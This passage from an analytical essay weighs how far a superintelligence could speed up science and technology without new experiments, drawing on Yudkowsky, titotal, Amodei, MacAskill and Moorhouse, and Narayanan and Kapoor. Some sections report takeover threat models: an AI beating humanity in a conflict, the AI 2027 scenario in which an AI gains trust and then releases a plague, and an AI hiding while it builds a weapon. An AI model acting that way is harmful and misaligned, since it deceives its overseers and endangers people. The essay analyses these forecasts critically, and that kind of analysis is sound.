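Kelly ridiculed much the same plan in the same year. But the story supports Kelly more than its moral suggests. A planet of geniuses thought for ten years without being able to choose between two theories, and then 128 new bits of data did much to settle the question. The final plot depends on experiments the aliens have already published and laboratories they have already built. It also depends on speed, since the people think about 60 billion times faster than the aliens. If they thought only 10,000 times faster, a figure MIRI now uses for superintelligence, three days would give them 82 years of thinking time.

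### The falling apple

In 2023 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* Titotal generously assumes that the AI can work out how the image file encodes a picture. From two frames, an AI might infer that the red patch is a solid object in three dimensions, because its markings shift most near the middle and vanish at one edge. A third frame would reveal acceleration. Later frames quickly become less informative, and frame 21 adds hardly anything to the first 20.

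More frames would not even lead the AI to Newton's law, which holds that all masses attract each other. Two apples falling side by side in a video do not visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence against the law. In titotal's example, the apples weigh 100 grams each and hang half a metre apart, so the pull between them is less than three trillionths of a newton. (titotal's own figure is ten times smaller because of an error in the apple's mass.) In ten seconds, with no air, each would move about a millionth of a millimetre. A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. To measure such a force in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts, a setup that would not arise by accident.

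Many other theories fit the video equally well. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or things might speed up unless something stops them. To reach Newton's theory, the AI would have to suppose that an unseen object, about 10^25 times heavier than anything in the picture, lies far below the frame. The two pictures in titotal's essay are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's law of gravitation nor Einstein's theory. An AI that confidently deduced general relativity from them would be wrong about the world in the pictures.

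Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, expresses the difficulty exactly. For any two theories,

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if Einstein is right) / (probability of the evidence if Newton is right).

For an apple falling a metre or so, the two theories predict the same pixels, so the fraction is 1 and a million more frames would not change the odds. Yudkowsky mentions this limit in the story, saying that a bit carries no information about something it isn't correlated with. He and titotal disagree about how often this limit matters.

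Yudkowsky and titotal are also partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky wrote only that the AI would consider Einstein's theory, but titotal takes him to mean that it would give the theory a decently high probability. The weaker claim is more defensible than titotal allows. One of titotal's rival explanations is that the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship, and Einstein began from almost the same idea, that nobody inside a closed box can distinguish gravity from acceleration. The summary on LessWrong's later rerun of the story has a still milder claim, that people could get about as far as Galileo, who found that falling things accelerate steadily. But a theory on a long list of candidates is not much use for engineering, because the AI has to know which candidate is right to build something that works.

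Neither side thinks a real AI would have so little data. titotal accepts that an AI with the results of all the historical experiments could have found the laws of physics much faster than people did, and today's models have already been trained on physics textbooks. The apple example is more relevant to questions for which nobody has yet collected the necessary measurements. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* says that an AI may learn from much less data than people need, but "it cannot do so from no data".

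*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* returns to Einstein with a better example. In 1919 British astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed sun and found that the sun's gravity bent their light as Einstein's theory predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares say that physics lost nothing by the eight-year wait, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's could not. They think scientists insist on new observations mainly because people are prone to hindsight and cheating.

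The wait was really less than four years, since Einstein finished the theory in November 1915. In 1911, eight years before the 1919 eclipse, he had published a prediction only half as large as the right one. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's case, because he corrected the figure by further thought before anyone had measured it. But he could check the finished theory against Mercury's orbit only because astronomers had been recording the planet's position for generations. The episode shows that old data, if it is the right data, can hold more than most experts find in it.

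The same page suggests that a cleverer civilisation could have tested the theory sooner, by observing black holes or putting clocks on satellites. In 1915 these tests would have required telescopes and rockets that did not exist, and building them would have taken longer than waiting for an eclipse. An AI today would have far more equipment available.

### Thinking that pays for more thinking

An AI that improved its own mind would also get better at choosing experiments. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to frame Good's intelligence explosion as a question about investment. An AI can use its thinking to find better algorithms or obtain more computers, which then let it do more thinking. He calls this gain the return on cognitive reinvestment, and whether an explosion happens depends on how large it is.

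He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Physicists use *k* for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor produces by splitting atoms. Suppose each improvement to an AI similarly leads to *k* further improvements of the same size. The total improvement is then 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *k*) if *k* is below 1. The total is twice the first improvement if *k* is 0.5, ten times if *k* is 0.9, and unlimited if *k* is 1 or more.

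Yudkowsky describes three futures. In the "fizzle", *k* is well below 1 because each further gain in ability takes exponentially more work, so even millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one copy would. In the "combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as he thinks it has been for the world economy, and growth accelerates gradually across many firms. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson. In the "explosion", which Yudkowsky expects, *k* is far above 1 and a single AI gets far ahead of everyone else.

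Fermi's reactor also shows why delays matter. With a *k* of 1.0006, its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late and the reaction could not grow without them. If it had not needed them, the same *k* would have doubled its output every tenth of a second. So a return above 1 does not make growth fast if a necessary step in each cycle takes a long time.

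Yudkowsky recognizes that experiments could have the same effect. Scientific instruments improve more slowly than software, and he writes that having to build new sensors and tools might act like the late neutrons and prevent a sudden explosion. Robbins, who deplores Yudkowsky's influence, makes a similar but less precise objection.

Yudkowsky then argues against it. In astronomy and particle physics, scientists book every minute on the equipment, so faster thinking would not help them much. But most laboratories shut at night. He infers that researchers' time limits most fields, and that an AI that found its tools too slow would work on better ones. The inference from closed laboratories is weak, because cells keep growing in the incubator after the staff go home. He also argues that if an AI could predict the shapes of proteins by pure thought, molecular machines would probably follow very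 soon. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved this problem for single proteins, and no such machines have followed. However, Yudkowsky was imagining a superintelligence with the solution, so what people have done with it only partly tests his claim.

Yudkowsky never measures *k* in the paper. He proposes that researchers write down each position as a set of growth curves, discard the curves that conflict with history and combine the rest into one model. He predicts that early attempts would mostly produce the answer "Dunno". He also leaves open how fast an AI would improve around human level, and whether it would do so smoothly or in jumps, which would determine how much warning people got. He doesn't think anyone can tell which decade it will happen in. Later researchers have built such models, with very different results.

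His own confidence rests on informal arguments, especially one from evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly quadrupled in size, and natural selection did not take exponentially longer over the later steps than the earlier ones. Greater intelligence therefore seems easier to find than the fizzle implies. This is reasonable evidence about how hard better minds are to design, but it does not show that anyone could design them without trials, because natural selection tested every change on living animals over millions of years.

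### Speed, copies and the lack of a ceiling

Bensinger and colleagues set out MIRI's present position in *The Problem*, relying more on a comparison than on growth curves. They write that a superintelligence would, at the very least, be like a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not intervene.

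At that speed the nation would do about 200 years of thinking every week. Bensinger and colleagues call this two hundred years of "scientific progress", but that is a mistake by their own account, because they grant a few lines later that testing would slow the scientists down. They still expect the scientists to win any conflict with humanity, much as a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one. The comparison fairly represents the value of technology, but the modern army also relies on nine centuries of accumulated experiments and factories.

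The figure of 10,000 is uncertain. MIRI's researchers derive it from hardware, noting that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. But a large language model may need hundreds of billions of operations to produce one word, so faster switching does not mean proportionally faster thought. Yudkowsky also acknowledged in 2013 that the first advanced AI might already be using so much computing power that nobody could easily speed it up. Still, current models write prose and code far faster than people, so a superintelligence would likely have a large speed advantage.

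An AI can also be copied. Training a human scientist takes about 25 years, but a company that has trained one capable model can run as many copies as its computers allow. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* imagines a civilisation of duplicated Marie Curies and John von Neumanns, who would soon notice that they were waiting for results and look for ways to shorten the delay. Copies help most when the work divides into separate parts, such as designing a thousand different tests, and less when each result determines the next experiment. Yudkowsky makes this point himself, citing the programmers' saying that nine women cannot produce a baby in a month.

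The other main premise is that intelligence can exceed the human level. Bensinger and colleagues argue that the size of the birth canal limited the human brain, while the builders of an AI can often add ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Evolution had also only begun to explore the possible designs for a mind. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* expresses the remaining room for improvement in "effective compute", which counts a better algorithm as extra hardware. It estimates that better software could raise effective compute by about 13 factors of ten, better chips by up to 6 and greater production on Earth by another 5.

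These estimates leave aside human constraints, and they concern the inputs to an AI, whereas Robbins' objection concerns the results it can achieve. Those results can stop improving even if its intelligence grows without limit. A perfect player of noughts and crosses still only draws against a competent adult, because a competent adult can always force a draw. A superhuman player has much more room to outperform people at chess and Go. War and biology surely resemble Go more than noughts and crosses, but the lack of a ceiling on intelligence does not show how far a superintelligence could outperform people in them.

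For physical technology, Yudkowsky and Soares argue from nature. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page of the book's supplement, points out that algae are solar-powered factories a thousandth of a millimetre across that can double their numbers in under a day, so such machines do not break the laws of physics. Yudkowsky and Soares treat biology as a minimum that good engineers could surpass, and they say that physical tests would probably not hinder a superintelligence much. The argument about what is physically possible is convincing, but it gives little support to the claim about tests, because something possible can still take a long time to develop, as the algae did.

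Other forecasters share MIRI's expectation of speed. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thinks a population of superhuman AIs would probably develop spacecraft that approach the speed of light, or something equally exotic, within a year or two. Even a slightly longer delay might matter a good deal. A reader who commented on the essay by Bensinger and colleagues thought three years of working with nearly human-level AI would make a takeover about a third as likely, since people would have time to study the systems before they became dangerous. A Lawfare review of the book similarly complains that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open both what would happen before the first superhuman AI and whether a hostile one would succeed.

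### Alexander and Pinker

The same dispute reached a wider audience in the autumn of 2026, when Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a debate. Pinker declined and instead published an open letter arguing that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

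Alexander (2026) answers in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that his case requires nothing philosophically difficult. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point the series will pass human beings. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good reason to think it will do so just below human level. He adds that Pinker has doubted further improvement since 2019, when GPT-2 was new, and has repeatedly been wrong.

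Alexander argues that intelligence is more than a loose collection of skills. He cites studies of rats, primates and birds in which animals that do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He finds the same pattern in AI, where the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in either.

This is a good reply to Pinker's claim that intelligence is not a quantity, and the forecasts also bear on his claim about knowledge. Election forecasters can all read much the same news and polls, and nobody can run the election twice. If a more capable model predicts better, it is getting more out of the same observations, as Yudkowsky says a superintelligence would. Alexander's most striking example is that an internal OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid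 flow. This supports less, because the problem belongs to pure mathematics, the field that Yudkowsky himself picked out as limited only by thinking. Solving it does not show that the model could manage with fewer experiments in medicine or engineering.

Pinker (2026) replied on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He notes that Alexander has put the probability of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. He opens by quoting the final scenes of *AI 2027* with evident disbelief. Before the AI in that story releases its plague, it spends about three months covering the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It also gives people cures for most diseases, ends poverty and raises the stock market to 20 times today's value.

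By then the AI has the equipment it needs, largely because people found the AI useful and believed it was safe. People who wanted the cures would presumably run many experiments for it.

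## The positions in between: faster progress, limited by other factors

Even with willing helpers, an AI would have to wait for its experiments to finish. Several writers accept this part of Robbins' argument but disagree with him, and with each other, about how fast technology would advance.

### Two numbers in one project

The ten-year drug shows how people can share a premise and reach very different forecasts. With 40% thinking and 60% experiments, it goes only about 1.67 times faster if AI makes the thinking 1,000 times faster, but about 16.6 times faster if better thinking also cuts the experiments needed to a tenth. Other combinations give these speed-ups:

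| Experiments needed | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1.56 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Half | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| A tenth | 10 | 16.6 | 16.7 |
| A hundredth | 22 | 156 | 167 |

The figures are only illustrative, since the 60:40 split is invented and the real one varies by field. But they show that the disagreement is about how many experiments an AI would still need. Once thinking is 1,000 times faster, speeding it up further adds almost nothing, while needing only a tenth of the experiments multiplies the overall speed-up by ten. Two people can therefore agree about how fast an AI will think and still differ by a factor of 100 about how much it will achieve. Kelly's essays belong near the top row, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect something near the bottom one.

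### Amodei's "marginal returns to intelligence"

A well-known estimate between those rows comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, the company Coxon left. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he describes what might happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. By this he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing laboratory work. Its owner could run millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a human, which Amodei calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

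He rejects the idea that such a country would transform the world within days, because intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He also rejects the idea that it would add very little, a worry he attributes to the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias, though he doubts either fully believes it.

Amodei looks for a position between these by borrowing the economic concept of marginal returns. The marginal return to an input is the extra output from one more unit of it when the other inputs stay the same. For example, an air force with more pilots than planes gains nothing from another pilot. Amodei proposes treating intelligence as an input too, and asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon.

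He lists five things that can hold intelligence back:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals and people respond only so fast, and many experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Like Kelly, Amodei thinks superintelligent particle physicists might do little better than today's until somebody built a bigger accelerator.
- Some systems are too complex to predict. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so if they double every day, measurements 1,000 times more precise extend a forecast by only about ten days.
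- People impose limits through laws, habits and politics.
- Physical laws set limits too, such as the speed of light.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these obstacles in time, for example by inventing a cell test to replace one on live animals. He also applies the list to Good's intelligence explosion. He writes that AI will probably help build better AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because factors other than intelligence will come to limit what the better AI can do.

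The limits that people impose are a special case, because Amodei assumes an AI that respects them. If it doesn't, he says, "we're back to talking about risks". A regulator can delay a company that wants approval for a medicine, but an AI making a weapon would not apply for approval. It would have to hide, which also takes time and effort. Still, the part of Robbins' argument about institutions applies much better to cures than to plagues.

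### Fifty years of biology in five

Amodei's main prediction is that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He starts by observing that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of the field's progress. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He guesses that with many more talented researchers, these discoveries would come at least ten times as often, and that most other progress in medicine would follow from them.

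Amodei gives three reasons for thinking that talent is the scarce input. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck or long searching. Successful projects are often small and short of money. And many discoveries could have come sooner. For example, he says scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could edit genes with it.

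This evidence is too weak to support Amodei's conclusion. A scientist who makes one great discovery gets a better laboratory and better students, which help with the next. Missed insight also explains only part of the CRISPR delay. Researchers noticed the repeated sequences in 1987 without knowing what they did. In 2005 several groups recognised fragments of viruses between the repeats by comparing them with published genomes, which is the kind of discovery from old data that Amodei has in mind. But other scientists had to sequence those genomes first, and it took an experiment published in 2007 to confirm that bacteria use the fragments as a defence. Cleverer biologists might have saved several years, but probably not all 25.

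Amodei relies more on running many experiments at once than on reducing their number, an idea he mostly leaves to a footnote. The table above describes a single project, but a field has thousands. Suppose a field needs to complete ten of the ten-year drug projects, which would take a century one after another. If AI makes the thinking almost instant but every project still needs its full six years of experiments, ten teams working at the same time can finish them all in six years without skipping any experiments. But if each project depends on the result of the one before, they take 60 years.

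So running projects in parallel can speed up a whole field about as much as needing fewer experiments would, if the projects are independent and someone funds the extra laboratories. Amodei thinks that many of the major discoveries, perhaps most, are independent.

The distinction also explains why he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average rate. He argues that experiments and new equipment impose a delay that parallel work can't remove. Few results would appear in the first year, however many came later.

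This faster progress doesn't require an AI that can deduce physics from a webcam. Using Amodei's figures for the speed of thought, a project that spends 60% of its time on experiments would go ten times faster if the AI also cut that time by a factor of between 6 and 10. He expects a drug that works very well to get through development in about a year, which would be a cut of roughly that size.

A tenfold acceleration would be slow compared with Coxon's "overnight", but still fast enough for the extinction forecasts. If people working without AI would need 30 years to develop a pathogen like the one in *AI 2027*, an AI that worked ten times faster would need three. Amodei doesn't find his own list of limits reassuring. In his sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeats his definition of powerful AI and says this is the level at which he begins to worry about civilisation. Axios' *Behind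 the Curtain* (2026) quotes his warning that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and may lack the maturity to use it.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill, a philosopher, and Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, arrive at a similar speed for technology as a whole. They do so by counting researchers, whereas Amodei looks at how biologists make discoveries.

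Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. By one estimate, the cognitive labour of AI grows about 25-fold a year, because each year companies get about ten times as much work from the same computing power and have about 2.5 times as much computing power to use. This makes little difference to science while AI does only a small part of the thinking. But if AI systems one day do as much of it as all human researchers together, then a year later, at the same rates of growth, the combined total would be about 13 times as large.

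MacAskill and Moorhouse do not assume that the rate will last. In their conservative case, electricity shortages have stopped training runs from getting any bigger, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort.

To convert effort into progress, they use a model from the economics of growth. In its usual form,

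new ideas per year = *δ* × *E*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*,

where *E* is research effort, *A* is the technology that already exists and *δ* is a constant. If *λ* is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the ideas, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. If *φ* is below 1, each further percentage point of growth takes more effort than the last, because researchers have already made the easier discoveries. (Chollet made the same two observations.) MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would take a 600-fold increase in effort over the ten years, or nearly a doubling every year.

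The size of this answer is easy to check. If research effort grows 4% a year, a century of it adds up to about 1,240 times this year's amount. If effort doubled every year, it would add up to about 1,020 times this year's amount in ten years. This leaves out duplication, which would raise the requirement, but even a much higher requirement would be far below ten million.

These figures count only thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that research also takes equipment, physical labour and experiments that people must run in sequence, and that thinking becomes less useful as it outgrows the rest. They allow for this by rounding the 600 up to 1,000 and multiplying by ten, then compare the resulting 10,000 with the growth they expect. They give the conservative figure for that growth as ten billion here but ten million in their table. Even ten million would be a thousand times what they need.

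The allowance is the weakest step. If experiments take 60% of a project and the AI can neither reduce them nor run more of them, the project can go at most 1.67 times as fast, whether the supply of thinking grows ten thousand-fold or ten million-fold. The calculation works only if more thinking can keep replacing experiments or making it possible to run more of them, and they would need to show how far it can do so.

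One of their arguments for it is that overall progress is an average, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation even if medicine did not advance. That is true, but such a decade would not produce the cures or plagues that the dispute is about.

Their better argument is that people would change how they use laboratories. If thinking were abundant, it would make sense to devote the equivalent of millions of years of thought to designing the most informative experiments and analysing every result in detail. Investors would also have a strong reason to build more laboratories, which people could staff at first and robots later. These changes would speed up medicine as well as mathematics, although building laboratories and robots takes years too.

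MacAskill and Moorhouse add that an AI could study a subject for the equivalent of a million years and master many fields at once. This would improve the quality of thinking, which would help most in fields held back by a lack of good ideas. After weighing the obstacles, they consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not.

They then argue that slow institutions are a reason for alarm. They ask the reader to imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 squeezed into a decade. The first moon landing would take place in 1929, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they'd had only 24 hours to decide. If technology accelerates tenfold and people do not, it is as though everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

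Robbins expects institutions to slow invention. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply, in effect, that the same institutional slowness would delay governments' responses even more than it delayed the inventions. This is a good reason not to feel safe just because governments are slow. But it assumes that new inventions would leave the laboratory and change the world before institutions adjusted to them.

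### The slower view: AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute that assumption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which both changed the world greatly, and they expect AI to do the same over decades.

They divide the process into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, as people learn to work with it and organisations, laws and customs change to suit it. Each stage has its own speed, and progress at one stage is weak evidence of progress at the next. In the slides for a World Bank talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*,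 Narayanan gives the example of a model that passes the bar exam. The model has shown that it can answer exam questions, which is not the work lawyers do.

His historical comparison is the electrification of factories. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power round the building. The big gains came mostly in the 1920s, some 40 years after the first power stations, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work. Better motors alone would not have produced these gains, because managers had to learn a different way to run a factory.

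Software can reach users much faster than motors can, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a product is different from using it. In their 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they point out that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. They also mention air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

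The ten-year drug can also illustrate their view. Suppose that after development it takes another ten years to reach most of the patients who need it, for a total of 20 years. If AI makes the thinking 1,000 times faster and cuts the time spent on experiments to a tenth, development takes about seven months, but distribution still takes ten years. The whole process is only 1.9 times faster, because distribution now takes up most of the time.

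The later stages can also hold back the earlier ones. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra sums up his idea that developers must try products such as self-driving cars in real conditions before they can learn from the products' failures. They have to wait for those failures to happen, and people may not want to be the test subjects. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, contrasts Waymo's cars, which still avoided motorways and snow after some 20 years of development, with the program AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself.

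Road testing is slow because fatal accidents are rare. In the United States, somebody dies in a road accident about once every 80 million miles driven. To be 95% confident that its cars are no more dangerous, a company would need them to drive about three times that distance, 240 million miles, without a death. A more intelligent car would drive better, but it would not complete the miles any sooner. The company could, however, test over far fewer miles by counting injuries as well as deaths, because injuries are far more common. Even road testing, then, takes less time when the test is well designed.

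According to *a distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan* on LessWrong, Narayanan would be most persuaded to change his mind if somebody developed a practical ability, such as driving or planning a wedding, purely or mostly in a laboratory. A general personal assistant that worked well from the start would also be "a big shift". Both tests are useful because they concern how much real-world trial and error an AI needs. Most new benchmark results would not change his mind, since he and Kapoor expect slow effects even if AI abilities keep improving quickly.

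### How far slow adoption protects anyone

The argument that AI will be adopted slowly is strongest for hospitals, courts and governments, which have to satisfy many people before they change anything, and weaker for the companies that make AI. Axios reported in January 2026 that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its AI. An intelligence explosion would require only a leading laboratory, not the average firm, to adopt AI, and the leading laboratories are among the quickest to do so. An AI that wanted to harm people also would not need them to adopt its weapon before using it.

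Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-improvement would make little difference. In their guide, they write that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. An AI could not remove a hospital's rules or a shortage of test data this way, but a better design might help it get around such limits, for instance by persuading the hospital or choosing a more informative test. In a note, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does come to improve itself.

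They also warn against taking a midpoint between their view and *AI 2027*, because the two rest on different accounts of how technology affects society. They think that if they are wrong, they are probably completely wrong. The AI Futures Project's forecasters agree that the gap is wide, and their *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress faces strict speed limits.

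In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan announced a new research organisation, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they now take the possibility of AI automating AI research seriously enough to test for it regularly. The guide had described researchers as nowhere close to self-improving AI. In the first tests, AI agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between open-ended work and tasks whose answers a computer can check, where AI has improved rapidly. A few rejected papers cannot show how long this gap will last, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

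Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and its bottlenecks. They group many heads of AI companies with some of the industry's harshest critics, because both expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. As an example, they link to Amodei's prediction of a compressed century. This is unfair to his essay, which discusses obstacles at length, though he does expect intelligence to overcome many of them within a few years.

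Others take the opposite position, treating existing institutions as fixed and wanting technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues imagine such a person hearing the claim that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. The person replies that the real bottleneck is clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues accept this answer but complain that the conversation usually ends there. They call identifying the bottleneck "only the *starting point* of analysis", and say the next step is to ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the tests or whether regulators could work differently.

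The complaint applies to Robbins too. He says experiments and institutions slow technology down, but he treats their present speed as permanent. The number and length of trials a new medicine needs depend partly on rules and methods that people can change, and they would have good reason to do so if an AI were producing cures faster than anyone could test them.

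## How much can be discovered without new experiments

Governments can relax the rules for testing a drug, but somebody still has to find out whether it works. Robbins and Yudkowsky disagree most directly about how much of that work a superintelligence could do by thinking. Every discovery combines reasoning, existing measurements and new trials, in proportions that vary widely between problems.

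### Wings, relativity and bombs

In the summer of 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright tested a glider that produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They had relied on published tables and on a figure for air pressure that engineers had used since the eighteenth century. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, a wooden box six feet long with a fan at one end, and tested up to 200 miniature wings in it. They used the results to design a better wing, and their next glider flew much as they expected. They made hundreds of glides to learn how to steer, then built a version with an engine and flew it on 17 December 1903.

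Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had much more money and a much more powerful engine than the Wrights. In 1896 he flew a steam-powered model for over half a mile. He then built a version large enough to carry a man and launched it by catapult from a houseboat on the Potomac, with a pilot who had never flown anything. It fell into the river in October 1903 and again on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights succeeded.

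Langley had also experimented for years, so the Wrights' success doesn't show that practice beats theory. His trials were less informative than theirs, because he could not learn to control an aircraft from a model with nobody aboard, and a frame that was strong enough at a small size may have been too weak at a large one. The Wrights thought harder about what to test, and a few months of testing miniature wings in a wind tunnel probably saved them years of crashes. They then used the results to design their propellers largely on paper, and the propellers worked well from the start.

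Some of what the Wrights needed was already in print. Langley had published a much better figure for air pressure ten years earlier, so a more careful reader might have avoided the first mistake. But nobody had published reliable measurements of the wing shapes they wanted. The case supports Robbins's claim that trials were necessary, but also Yudkowsky's claim that good judgement can reduce the number needed.

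Physics has cases that favour Yudkowsky more clearly. Albert Einstein was a patent clerk with no laboratory when he published his special theory of relativity in 1905. He assumed that the laws of physics, including the speed of light, are the same for everyone moving at a steady speed, and deduced that moving clocks run slow. The next year Walter Kaufmann published measurements of fast electrons that seemed to contradict the theory. Einstein stuck to it, and later measurements supported his reasoning over Kaufmann's experiment.

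Einstein did use old experiments, because the equations of electromagnetism he started from summarised decades of work with magnets and currents. His methods also did not always succeed, and he spent much of his last thirty years trying and failing to unite gravity and electromagnetism in one theory. He may have been past his best, but he also had very little evidence for choosing among the many possible theories.

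Physics World reported that at a recent debate, a speaker called Schwartz said AI could give physics "10,000 Einsteins a century instead of one". Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind replied that asking good questions is still entirely a human skill, though that may change. A more lasting problem is that 10,000 Einsteins with the evidence Einstein had later in life might produce 10,000 theories, all consistent with all existing measurements.

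Weapons are closer to what the extinction forecasts describe. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American bomb designers for their 1995 paper "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons". The designers had equations and some of the world's fastest computers, but they also had to judge when to trust the computer's approximations, a skill they learned over years from older colleagues and test explosions. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if testing stopped and the designers retired, some of the ability to make nuclear weapons could be lost, even if the documents survived.

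They also observed that later countries found the bomb hard to build, even with help. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviets did not test a copy until 1949. Britain had sent scientists to work on the American project, but still took from 1947 to 1952 to make its own bomb. These delays are weak evidence for tacit knowledge, since both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium.

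Some evidence suggests that new experiments are not always necessary. The uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima worked although nobody had tested one, because its design was simple and physicists had already measured the properties of uranium carefully. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no experience of weapons to design a bomb from published sources. After about two and a half years they had a design that the laboratory's experts thought would work. They built nothing, but when they wanted to run a test, they could describe it to experienced designers, who told them the likely result. This gave them feedback based on other people's experiments.

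### The mathematics of 2026

AI has made its most spectacular discoveries in mathematics, which needs no laboratory. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers by one of its models on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. For 42% of them the model also wrote a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A typical result took about three hours of computing, which they very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

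One of the papers, 199 pages long, concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on a single line. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The paper proves that there are none beyond a certain distance from the line, which nobody had previously proved for any fixed distance. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis six weeks later, on 20 November, working with the company's internal Claude models. djbinder adds that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months.

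Almost all of this came from thought. The models also used existing material heavily, but that material was published mathematics. The 199-page paper describes its main contribution as making two known methods work together. There must also have been many failed attempts, but they took place inside a computer and used only computing time. Leech and colleagues note that within days of the release three proofs had been removed and another 14 had needed repairs. These corrections didn't require anyone to build or measure anything either.

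Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which the models might have found by searching quickly through examples for an exception to some rule. Most of the others are general proofs, which is good reason to give up the belief that machines can only recombine data, without real reasoning.

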